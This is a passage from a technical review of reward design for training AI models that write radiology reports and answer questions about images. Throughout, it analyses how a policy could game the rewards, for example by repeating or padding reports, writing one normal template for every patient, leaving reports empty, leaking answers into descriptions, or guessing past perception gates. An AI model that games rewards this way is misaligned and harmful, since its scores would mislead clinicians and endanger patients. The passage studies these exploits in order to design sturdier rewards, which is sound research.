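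Hein and colleagues also tested the models on six other X-ray tasks, including questions about which diseases a film shows. CheXagent's average accuracy stayed between 75.4% and 76.2% after every kind of training, compared with 76.0% before. The training did no obvious damage to the model's vision, but the result also suggests that the higher report scores didn't come from better vision. The KTO model with BERTScore as the judge improved its CheXbert average by 14%, but its accuracy at identifying a single disease rose only from 62.8% to 63.2%, and at identifying several diseases it fell from 69.0% to 68.5%. It may have become better at reporting what it could already detect, or better at matching the references.

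Corbière and colleagues later tested padding directly. They altered all 200 candidate reports in ReXVal in the same way and rescored them with GREEN and with their own metric, RadMatch, which counts errors.

| Change to every report | Change in GREEN score | GREEN's τ_b with radiologists | Change in RadMatch errors | RadMatch's τ_b with radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.62 | – | 0.80 |
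| Whole report repeated | +0.08 | 0.63 | +0.02 | 0.80 |
| Five generic normal statements added | −0.06 | 0.54 | +0.08 | 0.79 |
| Three hedged abnormal statements added | −0.32 | 0.23 | +2.33 | 0.52 |

Repeating every report raised GREEN's scores without reducing its agreement with radiologists. A standard validation study would therefore have missed a weakness that a policy could exploit immediately. Repetition didn't raise RadMatch's scores because a repeated finding matches the same finding in the reference. This rules out only one known exploit, and Corbière and colleagues don't report training a policy on RadMatch.

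### A normal report written without the image

Corbière and colleagues also estimated how well a report can do without any image. For each dataset, they used the normal reports in the training data to build a template, a fixed report that describes a normal patient. They used this template as the report for every test patient and compared its clinically significant errors with those of 13 CT models and 10 chest X-ray models.

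| Dataset | Template, errors per report | Best model, errors per report | Models significantly better than the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merlin-CT (abdomen) | 5.34 | 5.38 | 0 of 10 |
| AMOS-MM (abdomen and pelvis CT) | 2.41 | 2.79 | 0 of 10 |
| CT-RATE (chest CT) | 2.11 | 1.67 | 2 of 11 |
| CTRG-Chest (chest CT) | 2.39 | 2.63 | 0 of 10 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-ray) | 2.53 | 2.08 | 3 of 10 |
| IU-Xray (chest X-ray) | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0 of 10 |
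| CheXpert Plus (chest X-ray) | 2.98 | 2.19 | 3 of 10 |

The CT models did significantly worse than the template in 38 of the 41 combinations of model and dataset. They found some real abnormalities but reported more false ones. They clearly reported some findings by default. One model, Merlin, reported a hysterectomy (surgical removal of the uterus) in 86% of the Merlin-CT patients whose reference described a prostate. Another, CT-CHAT, reported atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) in 57% of the CT-RATE patients who had it according to the reference and in 49% of the others.

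The comparison doesn't show that metric-based training caused these errors. Corbière and colleagues don't sort the models by training method, and Gundersen and colleagues say that at least three of the chest X-ray models (CheXagent, MAIRA-2 and MedGemma) were trained with supervised instruction tuning. Supervised training can also teach a model to write what reports usually contain.

The template's success depends on treating a missed finding and an invented one as equally bad. If an invented finding counts only a quarter as much, 13 of the 41 CT combinations beat the template instead of two. This weighting may be closer to what a doctor wants, since the template conveys only 1% of the significant findings on Merlin-CT, while the best model conveys about a quarter. Some claims counted as errors may also be correct, because the references leave out some true findings. This could easily change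 the result on Merlin-CT, where the best model would tie the template if 3% of its unsupported claims didn't count as errors. On AMOS-MM, it would tie only if 69% didn't count.

Three older metrics, GREEN, BERTScore and RadGraph-F1, ranked the template above every model on AMOS-MM, CT-RATE and CTRG-Chest. A CT policy trained on one of these metrics could therefore outscore all the tested models by ignoring the scan and writing the same normal report for every patient. Metrics that score only labels for abnormalities ranked the template last on the two chest CT datasets.

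RadMatch's error count resists padding, but it would have a similar problem if used as a reward. On AMOS-MM and CTRG-Chest, an empty report gets the same error count as the template. A policy that still produces at least as many false findings as correct ones would do best by writing nothing.

### Rewards designed to avoid these problems

In *RadAgent*, Roschewitz, Styppa and colleagues (2026) designed a reward for chest CT reports that gives a normal template no credit when the patient has abnormalities. They rejected the GREEN metric because a templated list of normal findings can score well while missing the disease. Their reward for report quality adds two F1 scores, one for 18 common abnormalities and one for all abnormal findings, which a language model extracts and matches. They used this reward to train a 14-billion-parameter language model that could call ten tools, including CT-CHAT,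 which wrote the first draft of the report.

Macro-F1 over the 18 abnormalities rose from about 16% for CT-CHAT alone to about 22%. The system also beat CT-CHAT on scans from another institution. But the 18-label score was part of the reward, so part of the gain comes from training on the same metric used in the test. The untrained agent had already beaten CT-CHAT on macro-F1, so access to the tools also explains some of the gain.

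Roschewitz and colleagues also rewarded the agent for using its tools sensibly. Without this reward for the sequence of tool calls, the agent stopped following its diagnostic checklist. A reward for the finished report gave it no incentive to examine the scan thoroughly.

An F1 score for abnormalities can also encourage guessing. By the rule above, if the best attainable F1 is 0.30, a policy gains by reporting any abnormality with more than a 15% chance of being in the reference. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation*, let the user set this trade-off. Their clinical reward, which makes up 90% of the total, is

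λ × precision + (1 − λ) × recall,

computed from CheXbert labels. The rest rewards word overlap with the reference. During training, the model receives a random λ between 0 and 1 for each example, and it learns to write more cautiously when λ is high. Afterward, a hospital could choose a low λ for screening and a high one for confirming a diagnosis.

Precision rose and recall fell steadily as λ increased, so the control works. The highest F1 came at λ = 0.3.

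| MIMIC-CXR | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-overlap reward only | 54.6% | 39.6% | 45.9% |
| With the clinical reward, λ = 0.3 | 50.5% | 65.6% | 57.1% |

Training with the clinical reward added 26 correct positive labels and about 31 false positives for every 100 positive labels in the references. F1 improved by 11 points, but whether patients would benefit depends on what the false positives are.

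A low λ is risky because, at λ = 0, a model can get a perfect clinical reward without seeing the image by mentioning every abnormality on CheXbert's list. Only the small word-overlap term discourages this. Chen and colleagues also count uncertain findings as positive, so "pneumonia can't be excluded" earns as much as "pneumonia".

The researchers removed repeated sentences from all the reports before scoring them, which would hide a common sign of reward hacking. The two sample reports in the paper share five sentences word for word, including "the lungs are clear", although one patient had signs of emphysema. This overlap is a reason to check whether the model has collapsed onto a template, though two examples can't establish that it has.

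Gulluk, Van Puyvelde and colleagues (2026), in *SDR*, addressed a different weakness, the dependence of some metrics on wording and order. They split both reports into sentences, turn each sentence into an embedding and measure how far apart the two sets are. Their Chamfer distance is

½ (average distance from each generated sentence to the nearest reference sentence + average distance from each reference sentence to the nearest generated one).

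The reward is 1 minus this distance. An alternative, the Hausdorff distance, uses only the worst-matched sentence, so one stray claim can determine the reward.

Both depend on embeddings from a general-purpose sentence encoder, which may place "There is a small pleural effusion" close to "There is no pleural effusion" because they share a topic and most of their words. Suppose the distance between those two sentences is 0.05, the distance between unrelated sentences is 0.30, and the reference report lists a small effusion and a normal heart. A report that denies the effusion and calls the heart normal would score higher (0.975) than one that leaves out the effusion and only calls the heart normal (0.925).

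In experiments with three small models, scores improved modestly on average. On MIMIC-CXR, GRPO with the Hausdorff reward raised BERTScore from 0.316 to 0.336, RadGraph-F1 from 0.202 to 0.219 and CheXbert F1 from 0.495 to 0.515. Individual models didn't always improve on every metric. On ReXGradient, another collection of chest X-ray reports, the Chamfer reward raised the BERTScore of a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL from 0.339 to 0.367 but lowered its RadGraph-F1 from 0.247 to 0.224.

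A second experiment by Gulluk and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that these metrics can rise even when models use the image no better. They had several models write multiple reports per X-ray and kept the report closest to the training reports, which describe other patients. This selection used neither the X-ray nor the patient's own reference report.

| ReXGradient | RadGraph-F1, random choice | RadGraph-F1, most typical report | CheXbert F1, random choice | CheXbert F1, most typical report |
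|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small | 0.155 | 0.229 | 0.711 | 0.726 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.167 | 0.216 | 0.699 | 0.722 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, trained with the Chamfer reward | 0.282 | 0.282 | 0.731 | 0.729 |

Choosing reports that sounded typical was enough to raise Mistral-Small's RadGraph-F1 by 47%. That figure is somewhat inflated because it is the best result from several selection rules. Still, RadVLM gained 36% on a version of the same metric after GRPO with RadCliQ, so a gain of that size needn't mean that a model reads X-rays better.

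Selection didn't help the model trained with the Chamfer reward (last row), whose scores barely varied between random seeds. Its sampled reports were probably nearly identical, which left little to choose from.

### Radiologists' readings before and after training

The direct way to settle these doubts is to have radiologists check a model's reports against the X-rays, both before and after the model is trained on a metric. The only published attempt seems to be by Hein and colleagues. They had one board-certified radiologist mark the correct and incorrect statements in reports on three cases, which the researchers had chosen because they were interesting.

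In the first case, CheXagent-2 missed small effusions on both sides and wrongly described part of the lungs as clear. After DPO with GREEN as the judge, it reported the effusions and no longer made the false claim. The trained models also did better in the other two cases, although some reports were repetitive. GREEN was a better judge than BERTScore according to the radiologist's marks, but the reverse was true according to CheXagent's CheXbert scores.

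Training didn't fix every error in the first case. Before training, the model's report described the outline of the heart and central chest as "stable", which implies a comparison with an earlier scan that the model had never received. After training, the report used the word twice. Radiologists often write "stable" in MIMIC-CXR, so a reward based on their reports does little to discourage it.

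## Can a report be scored against the image instead of a reference?

A report can be scored against the image, but the score then depends on how well another model reads that image. RadRef, the most thoroughly documented metric of this kind, ranks reports about as well as good reference-based metrics and does relatively well on omissions. It does poorly at ranking model-written reports by their invented findings.

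An image-based metric could catch a small effusion that both the model and the radiologist leave out, an omission that a comparison of the texts would not penalize. It could also credit a true finding that the reference lacks, like the healed rib fracture. Such gaps are normal, since Jeong and colleagues list completeness among the ordinary differences in how radiologists write. Training is another reason to want an image-based score. Zuo, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Language Optimization* that GRPO with text-based rewards improved a model's reports but apparently did little for its image encoder.

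### How RadRef scores a report

Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues built *RadRef* around a list of 69 chest findings. The metric needs the X-ray, the report and the reason for the scan, and it works in five steps:

1. The vision-language model MedGemma-27B answers two opposite questions about each finding, such as "Is pleural effusion present in the chest X-ray?" and "Is the chest X-ray free of pleural effusion?" If p and a are its probabilities of answering "yes" to each, the belief in the finding is (p + 1 − a) / 2. A model that says yes to everything gets a belief of 0.5 instead of a confident error.
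2. RadVLM writes five descriptions of the X-ray without any prompting about particular findings. If the share that mention a finding is higher than the belief, that share replaces the belief.
3. When a specific finding and a broader term for it both have support, the metric keeps only the specific one, so that one abnormality doesn't count twice.
4. GPT-4o mini marks each finding as asserted, denied or unmentioned in the report. "Possible effusion" counts as asserted, and "lungs are clear" counts as denying every finding it rules out.
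5. Each claim gets a score, and the metric combines the scores.

The scores come from the Brier score, which measures the squared error of a forecast. If the belief is b, asserting the finding has an expected error of 1 − b, denying it has an expected error of b, and a forecast of 50% has an error of 0.25. RadRef treats silence as the 50% forecast and scores each claim by how far it improves on 0.25:

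asserted: b − 0.75

denied: 0.25 − b

unmentioned: 0.

| Belief in an effusion | Report asserts it | Report denies it | Report doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | +0.20 | −0.70 | 0 |
| 0.80 | +0.05 | −0.55 | 0 |
| 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0.20 | −0.55 | +0.05 | 0 |
| 0.02 | −0.73 | +0.23 | 0 |

Leaving a finding out scores best when the model's belief that it is present is between 0.25 and 0.75. This is better than rewarding a confident "no effusion" on a hazy film, but the rule gives no credit for expressing doubt, because it counts a hedged finding the same as a definite one.

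The combined score gives more weight to confident beliefs and to findings that bear on the reason for the scan. A directly relevant finding counts 100 times as much as an unrelated one. Each claim's score is also multiplied by √|b − 0.5|, which shrinks it. RadRef then divides the total by the most credit any set of claims could have earned on that X-ray without this multiplier. RadRef doesn't penalize a report for omitting a finding, but the report misses the credit.

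In one real case, the radiologist reported an effusion with a belief of 0.80, and the model MAIRA-2 left it out. Reporting the effusion added only 0.01 to the radiologist's score, while stating that there was no pneumothorax added 0.08 to each report's score. The radiologist's report scored 0.20 in total, and MAIRA-2's scored 0.04.

### Agreement with radiologists

Schwartz and colleagues first tested RadRef on ReXVal, comparing only reports about the same X-ray. The table shows how often each metric gave the better score to the report with fewer errors, excluding pairs it scored equally.

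| Agreement on ReXVal | False findings and omissions | False findings | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON | 76.9% | 77.7% | 68.7% |
| GREEN | 73.9% | 71.4% | 68.5% |
| RadRef | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.2% |
| RadGraph-F1 | 65.3% | 67.2% | 49.7% |

RadRef gave different scores to only 61.8% of the pairs and tied on the rest. If each tie counts as half right, its agreement drops from 73.1% to 64.3%, and CRIMSON leads by 8.3 points, though the 95% interval for that lead just includes zero. Ties would matter in training, since GRPO learns nothing from a group of equal scores. The third step, which keeps only the most specific findings, raised agreement from 68.6% to 73.1% but also produced more ties. With ties counted as half right, the gain is only about 1.2 points.

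ReXVal can't test RadRef's main advantage, because its radiologists counted errors against the reference text.

In a second study, which avoids this problem, two radiologists checked 200 reports against the X-rays from 100 imaging exams without knowing who had written each report. Each exam had one report by a radiologist and one by MAIRA-2 or LLaVA-Rad. For ranking each exam's two reports by omissions, RadRef's correlation with the two readers' average count was τ_b = 0.295, compared with 0.386 between the readers. This comparison slightly favors RadRef, because an average of two readers is less noisy than either reader alone. The 95% intervals are also wide, at 0.10 to 0.47 for RadRef and 0.20 to 0.55 for the readers.

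Part of RadRef's success may come from giving higher scores to reports with more asserted findings. In a larger set of 498 studies, it scored the radiologist's report above LLaVA-Rad's 64.1% of the time. Simply choosing the report with more asserted findings picked the radiologist's 62.2% of the time. The difference was larger against MAIRA-2, with 66.5% for RadRef and 56.8% for choosing by number of findings.

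The results for invented findings are weaker. Among the 100 model-written reports, RadRef's ranking by false findings agreed with the two readers 50.1% and 51.9% of the time, which is about chance. RadRef-FF, a variant that counts only assertions with a belief below 0.25, reached 53.4% and 61.7%. CRIMSON reached 75.8% and 76.0% without using the image. RadRef-FF did better at comparing the radiologist's report with the model's on the same X-ray, where its τ_b was 0.29, compared with 0.15 for counting assertions.

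CRIMSON's lead comes from comparing reports about different patients, where report length can distort the results. On ReXVal, where longer reports tend to have more errors, pooling all the patients raised BLEU-4's agreement from 45.1% to 70.7%, and every reference-based metric gained between 7 and 26 points. RadRef, whose correlation with length was only −0.099, lost 9.3 points.

### How much depends on the image, and on the model reading it

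To confirm that RadRef uses the X-ray, Schwartz and colleagues scored the ReXVal reports against other patients' X-rays in 20 random re-pairings. Agreement with the correct X-rays was 4.1 standard deviations above the average for the wrong ones. Replacing the reason for the scan had less effect: it reduced RadRef's preference for radiologists' reports over MAIRA-2's by 2.7 points, and the interval included zero.

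Changing the model that answers the questions made a large difference.

| Model answering the questions | Separation of present and absent findings (AUC) | Confident beliefs | Agreement on ReXVal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 0.824 | 55.2% | 73.1% |
| Lingshu-32B | 0.696 | 36.2% | 68.6% |
| RadVLM-7B | 0.878 | 6.5% | 60.0% |
| MedGemma-4B | 0.587 | 37.8% | 43.3% |

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. RadVLM separated present from absent findings best, but the probabilities it assigned were rarely below 0.25 or above 0.75, so its correct readings seldom received credit. With MedGemma-4B, the metric ranked reports worse than chance. The AUC figures treat radiologists' reports as the truth, so any omissions or mistakes in those reports affect the figures.

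Another test used an empty report, which always scores zero. Under RadRef, it beat MAIRA-2's report in 30.7% of 150 studies, compared with 10.7% under GREEN and 54.7% under CRIMSON. In a larger set, RadRef scored 23.4% of the radiologists' own reports below zero, worse than an empty report. Nobody checked whether the radiologists or the image beliefs were wrong in those cases. Switching between MedGemma and Lingshu changed the share of reports below zero by 15.4 points, while switching the model that parses the report changed it by at most 1.8 points. This suggests errors in reading the images are a large part of the problem.

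### Image-text similarity

A simpler approach skips the list of findings and measures how well the whole text matches the image. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, turns an image and a caption into one vector each. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, use the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cosine, 0).

CLIPScore's correlation with one set of expert ratings of photo captions was 0.512, compared with 0.439 for CIDEr, a standard metric that measures word overlap with reference captions. It also scored a true caption above a copy with one wrong noun 87.2% of the time. It is fast enough to use in training. At the reported 4,000 captions a minute, a single consumer graphics card could score 1.2 million in five hours.

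Radiology reports are harder to score this way because much of their content describes findings that are absent. *The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2025) reports that Stanford's CheXagent model handles negation poorly when retrieving X-rays. If "effusion" and "no effusion" produce similar vectors, a similarity score will barely distinguish a false report from a true one.

Dawidowicz, Hirsch and Tal (2024), in *Image-aware Evaluation of Generated Medical Reports*, keep the reference and add the image. Their metric, VLScore, treats the vectors of the image, the reference and the generated report as the corners of a triangle. A smaller triangle gives a higher score:

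VLScore = max(1 − area / 890, 0).

VLScore responds to details that other metrics miss. Changing the location of a finding reduced its average score to 0.72, while changing an uninformative word left it at 0.91. The same changes gave RadGraph-F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.97. VLScore's correlation with radiologists on ReXVal was 0.718, compared with 0.515 for RadGraph-F1, but these correlations appear to pool all patients, so report length may have inflated them.

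The triangle also has no area when its corners lie on one line. A report identical to the reference therefore gets a perfect score whatever the image shows, and so does a very different report whose vector falls on the line through the image and reference vectors. There doesn't seem to be a published test of how well image-text similarity without a reference agrees with radiologists' judgments.

### Checking the findings a report states

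Fact-checkers test each stated finding separately. *Fact-Checking of AI-Generated Reports* (2023) introduced this approach for radiology, with a checker trained on real and fake sentences paired with X-rays. In *Anatomically-Grounded Fact Checking of Automated Chest X-ray Reports* (2024), Mahmood, Reyes and colleagues used a later checker to correct generated reports and measured a quality improvement of more than 40%.

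The newest version also checks where a finding is. Mahmood, Machado-Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports*, made 27 million false examples by reversing, moving or replacing real findings. Given an X-ray and a finding, their model predicts whether the finding is real and draws a box around its location. Its accuracy was 90% to 94% on four datasets.

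Most of the examples are fake, though. If the test sets have the same mix as the full datasets, always answering "fake" would be right about 92% of the time on MS-CXR, where the model scored 94%. The result on VinDr-CXR is more convincing, at 90% compared with 73% for always answering "fake".

Mahmood and colleagues also report a concordance of 0.997 between the errors their checker finds and those found using the ground truth. This comparison appears to use averages over all the reports from each report-writing model. These averages can match even if the checker is often wrong about individual reports, which GRPO must rank. The checker also ignores omissions, so a policy could avoid detected errors by writing less.

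RAD-LINTER covers omissions by checking each report against a fixed list of nine findings. An image classifier scores each finding, and a small language model compares the scores with the report. Cheng, Wen and Lu (2026), in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*, first made a test by inserting errors into reports, but a model could do well on it without the image scores. Their new test combines two real reports with two real sets of scores to make four pairs. Each report and each set of scores appears in one consistent pair and one inconsistent pair, so a checker that uses only the report or only the scores gets 50%. RAD-LINTER got 98.5%, compared with 80.5% for keyword rules.

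That result shows that a small model can compare a report with image scores very accurately, but not that the scores are right. If the classifier wrongly gives a high score for effusion, the test counts a true "no effusion" as an error.

### What a policy would learn from such a reward

No published experiment seems to have used RadRef or an image-based fact-checker as a training reward. But RadRef's scoring rule shows what a policy would learn if it were trained to maximize the RadRef score.

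Suppose a patient has an effusion but the belief is only 0.10. Before weighting, reporting the effusion scores −0.65 and denying it scores +0.15. Under the formula for KL-penalized training with β = 0.2, this gap of 0.80 divides the odds of reporting the effusion rather than denying it by about 55. If those are the only two options, a policy that initially reported the effusion 90% of the time ends up reporting it 14% of the time.

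An image-blind grader would push the policy in the same direction on every film. RadRef pushes it in a direction that depends on the film, so training does encourage the policy to use the image. But the policy learns to use the image to predict how MedGemma would read it, including MedGemma's mistakes. Such a policy could change its answers appropriately when someone swaps the images and still miss the same effusions as MedGemma.

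A weak image reader could even reward a model for inventing findings. MedGemma-4B's average belief was 0.746 for findings that a ReXVal candidate asserted and the reference denied. The average penalty would be 0.004 for repeating the false claim and 0.496 for denying it. With MedGemma-27B, whose average belief was 0.302, the penalties would be 0.448 for repeating it and 0.052 for denying it.

RadVLM's descriptions reintroduce patterns from report text into the reward, because they can raise the belief in a finding but never lower it. If four of five descriptions mention atelectasis only because reports often do, the belief in atelectasis is at least 0.80, and the policy is rewarded for reporting it.

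A policy could also raise its score a lot without writing a better report. A report that made exactly the claims these beliefs support would score between 0.50 and 0.71, while the radiologists' reports averaged 0.055. Part of the gap exists because radiologists don't comment on dozens of findings, but a policy could close much of it by listing findings as absent. Suppose ten findings count equally, with a belief of 0.95 for effusion and 0.05 for each of the other nine. A template that denies those nine and never mentions effusion gets 90% of the best possible score. If the reason for the scan makes each of the nine count only 9% as much as effusion, the template gets 45%. The relevance weights therefore help only when the reason for the scan points to the disease.

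RadRef doesn't score the side or severity of a finding, and it ignores any finding outside its list. A policy could therefore get the side or severity wrong, or invent an unlisted finding, without losing points.

The closest experiments used image-text similarity as the reward. In *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022), training a captioning model only on CLIPScore raised its average score from 0.758 to 0.860. CLIP also retrieved the right photo more often from the model's captions than from human ones (42.5% compared with 29.5%). But the captions degenerated into strings such as "terminal window motion position area motionn". Adding a reward for grammar fixed most of this, though it lowered the average CLIPScore to 0.793. People then preferred these captions to those of a model trained on CIDEr by 51% to 31%. This suggests that an image-based reward can help when another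 reward blocks its most obvious exploit.

Bose, Rajendran and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Alignment of Medical Vision-Language Models for Grounded Radiology Report Generation*, tried something similar with chest X-rays. Their method, VALOR, first trains a model with GRPO on reference-based metrics. A second stage ranks the reports in each group by their similarity to the X-ray and mixes that rank into the reward:

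R = (1 − λ) × reference-based reward + λ × similarity rank.

The rank runs from 0 for the least similar report to 1 for the most similar, so a trivial difference in similarity can affect the reward as much as a large one.

| MIMIC-CXR | F1 for 14 findings | GREEN |
|---|---|---|
| Without the similarity reward | 61.9 | 0.26 |
| λ = 0.5 | 63.7 | 0.29 |
| λ = 1 | Did not converge | – |

With large values of λ, the reports collapsed into lists of disease terms. The gains at λ = 0.5 are modest and reported without error bars, and some may come from the extra training in the second stage. All the accuracy metrics in the evaluation compare reports with references, not with the X-rays.

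## Which grounding checks still work when the policy is trained against them?

A check still works under training if looking at the image is the easiest way for the policy to score well on it. Rewards for drawing boxes on the image and for answering short factual questions about it come closest to meeting this standard. Rewards for describing the image, or for reacting when part of it is removed, are less reliable because a policy can earn them without seeing the image correctly.

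The word "grounded" covers two properties. An answer depends on the image if it would change with the image, and it is true to the image if the image supports it. A policy that writes "no pneumothorax" on every film is right about most patients without depending on the film, but to be right on films that need different answers, it would have to depend on them. Dependence doesn't guarantee truth, because a policy that confuses left and right can write reports that depend closely on the film and still put every one-sided effusion on the wrong side.

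### Drawing boxes on the film

Besides report writing, Gundersen and colleagues trained RadVLM to locate things. The prompt names a body part, an abnormality or a phrase from a report, and the policy answers with the coordinates of one or more boxes. The reward pairs each predicted box with at most one annotated box and measures their overlap as PerPO does, by shared area over combined area. The result is a soft version of F1, which one can write as

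soft F1 = 2 × sum of matched overlaps / (predicted boxes + annotated boxes).

If the film has one annotated box and the policy's box overlaps it by 0.6, the score is 0.6. Adding a second box elsewhere lowers it to 0.4, so covering the film with guesses doesn't raise the score.

The evaluation used a stricter measure, mean average precision, which counts a box as correct only if the overlap exceeds 0.5.

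| Mean average precision | Anatomy | Abnormalities | Phrases, MS-CXR | Phrases, PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadVLM | 82.1 | 44.2 | 84.6 | 59.0 |
| RadVLM after GRPO | 84.5 | 45.9 | 87.9 | 63.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | 11.1 | 5.1 | 19.0 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3-VL after GRPO | 79.0 | 36.0 | 79.4 | 55.3 |

A policy can't raise these scores by copying a hospital's writing style. The easiest shortcut is to learn where things usually are. Suppose the heart fills a box 10 cm square, and a policy that always draws the box in the average position is 1 cm off in both directions. The overlap is 81/119, or 0.68, which counts as correct. The same error on a nodule 2 cm across gives an overlap of 1/7, or 0.14. Part of Qwen3-VL's jump on anatomy could therefore come from learning the average position of each organ, along with the expected output format. Average positions help less with abnormalities, although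 the phrase "left pleural effusion" already narrows the location to one corner of the film.

Small findings are harder to guess and also harder to learn, because GRPO learns nothing when every box misses the finding. *MedLoc-R1* (2026) starts with a lenient reward for overlap and tightens it as the policy improves. This gave better accuracy and more stable training than ordinary GRPO on three medical benchmarks.

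The box reward trains the policy to locate findings but not to decide whether they exist, because a prompt that requests the location of an effusion has already established that there is one. Gundersen and colleagues also ran GRPO separately for boxes and for reports, and neither run penalized a policy for reporting an effusion that it couldn't locate.

### Boxes and findings in one reward

*Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (Musinguzi, Katumba and Mitra, 2026) scores both the location and the text of each finding. The policy, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, first lists regions of the chest, each with a box and a short finding, and then writes the report. The reward is zero if the output is in the wrong format. Otherwise, the reward for each region is the overlap between its box and the correct one, plus the RadGraph-F1 of the finding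 if that overlap exceeds 0.25. The correct boxes and findings come from Chest ImaGenome, a dataset that links phrases in MIMIC-CXR reports to 38 anatomical regions.

Neither part of the reward worked alone. When rewarded only for the boxes, the policy placed them well but duplicated findings. When rewarded only for the findings, it attached correct findings to the wrong regions and did worse than with no reward.

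With the combined reward, the model's reports scored a RadGraph-F1 of 27.9 on MIMIC-CXR and 36.5 on IU X-ray, compared with 25.7 and 24.7 for the RadVLM that Gundersen and colleagues trained on reports alone. But UniRG-CXR, which was trained on report metrics without boxes, scored 26.7 and about 36 on the same datasets, so it's unclear how much the boxes contributed.

The gate is also easy to pass. The boxes mark regions such as a lung or the heart, not the abnormality itself. A 10 cm box can be off by more than 3.5 cm both horizontally and vertically and still overlap by 0.25. A policy could draw all 38 regions in their average positions, call most of them normal and earn much of the reward. The factual part of the reward compares text with text. So do the evaluation metrics, which include RadGraph-F1 itself. The reward ties each finding to a place but doesn't check what the film shows there.

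*UR²-MLLM* (2026) adds such a check by rewarding similarity between the part of the X-ray inside the box and the sentence the policy writes about it. Almost any sentence about chests is somewhat similar to almost any part of a chest X-ray, so the method subtracts the sentence's similarity to a randomly chosen region as an image-blind baseline. But "the heart is normal in size" could still match a box around the heart better than a random box, even if the heart is enlarged.

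### Factual questions as a gate

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning*, test perception directly. Their method, PEARL, gives each training question a checklist of simple questions about the image, which GPT-4.1 writes from the original question and answer. For a geometry problem, the checklist might include the size of a labeled angle. The policy answers the checklist five times, in separate attempts from its reasoning, and a program scores the answers. The average score, p, has three effects:

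- If p is 0, the policy skips reasoning training on that problem.
- Otherwise, PEARL multiplies the advantages of the reasoning attempts by p or 0.5, whichever is smaller.
- The checklist answers also earn their own reward, with a weight of 0.1 in the training objective.

Looking at a diagram is usually the easiest way to get an angle right, so this method checks whether the policy's claims about the image are true, at least for the details in the checklist. Its accuracy depends on GPT-4.1, much as VAPO's reward depends on GPT-5's labels.

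A policy that ignores the image can open the gate by guessing. Suppose a checklist has three questions and the policy has a 10% chance of guessing each one correctly. Over five attempts at the checklist, it has a 79% chance of getting at least one answer right, which opens the gate. Its average score would be only about 0.1, so the multiplier would still shrink the update to a fifth of its maximum. But guesses on yes/no questions average 0.5, which gives the update full weight. That would be a problem in radiology, where "Is there an effusion?" is a natural checklist question.

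The multiplier is also the same for every reasoning attempt on a given problem. If the policy reads the diagram in one attempt and guesses from the wording in another, and both answers are right, both attempts are reinforced equally. The gate therefore changes which problems the policy learns from but doesn't favor the attempts that used the image.

Zhang and colleagues added the parts one at a time.

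| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, six benchmarks | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 40.1% |
| GRPO | 44.2% |
| With the checklist reward | 45.8% |
| Also with relaxed filtering of examples and no KL penalty | 46.7% |
| Also with the gate and the multiplier | 47.9% |

The third step has little to do with perception, so 2.8 of the 3.7 points gained over GRPO come from the checklist and the gate. With the checklist reward weighted at 0, the average was only 44.8%. If the gate and multiplier were still active in that run, they contribute little without a direct reward for reading the image.

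A longer checklist of questions, which a model wrote from a detailed description of each image, didn't help and gave an average of 45.5%. The results carry over to a stronger model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Ordinary GRPO lowered its average from 62.0% to 61.1%, while PEARL raised it to 63.5%.

### Answering again without the image

*Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write a description of the image, then its reasoning, then an answer. The same model then receives the question and the description without the image, and earns a second reward if it gets the right answer again. The description should therefore contain everything in the image that is needed to answer the question.

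A policy can pass this check by writing the answer in the description. If the question is "What is the area of the triangle?", the description can end with "so its area is 24", and the second attempt can copy the number. The policy may have used the image to find that number, but the check adds nothing to the ordinary reward for a correct answer. If the question can be answered from its wording alone, the policy can pass with any description, including a false one.

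For many radiology questions, the evidence and the answer are the same. "There is fluid at the left base" both describes the film and answers "Is there an effusion?", so a rule against stating the answer would also rule out the description. Checking a full report by re-answering would work only if someone supplied questions with known answers.

Li and colleagues' update may have a further problem. Their formula applies the second reward to the tokens of the second attempt, which come after the description. If their code follows the formula, this reward teaches the model to reason from descriptions and improves the descriptions only indirectly.

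Across seven benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL averaged 52.2% accuracy with Vision-SR1, up from 50.7% with an answer-only reward. The 3-billion-parameter version rose from 47.1% to 48.8%. Li and colleagues also define a more direct measure of grounding, the Language Shortcut Rate. It is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly but that an outside judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, can't answer correctly from the model's description.

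| Language Shortcut Rate | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Without the second reward, reported average | 10.4% | 10.1% |
| With it, reported average | 9.4% | 9.8% |
| Without it, simple average of the seven benchmarks | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| With it, simple average of the seven benchmarks | 8.4% | 8.7% |

The reported averages may give more weight to some benchmarks. Either way, the 7-billion-parameter model barely changed, and on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about photos, its rate rose from 10.8% to 13.4%. The measure also misses the main exploit because it counts a description that contains the answer as a success.

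*Seeing with You* (Miao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) addresses that exploit with a method called PRCO. The same model acts as the Observer, which writes four captions tailored to the question, and as the Solver, which answers the question eight times from each caption. A caption's reward is the fraction of those answers that are correct, or zero if a separate language model judges that the caption gives the answer away. This reward applies to the captions themselves, unlike the formula in *Vision-SR1*.

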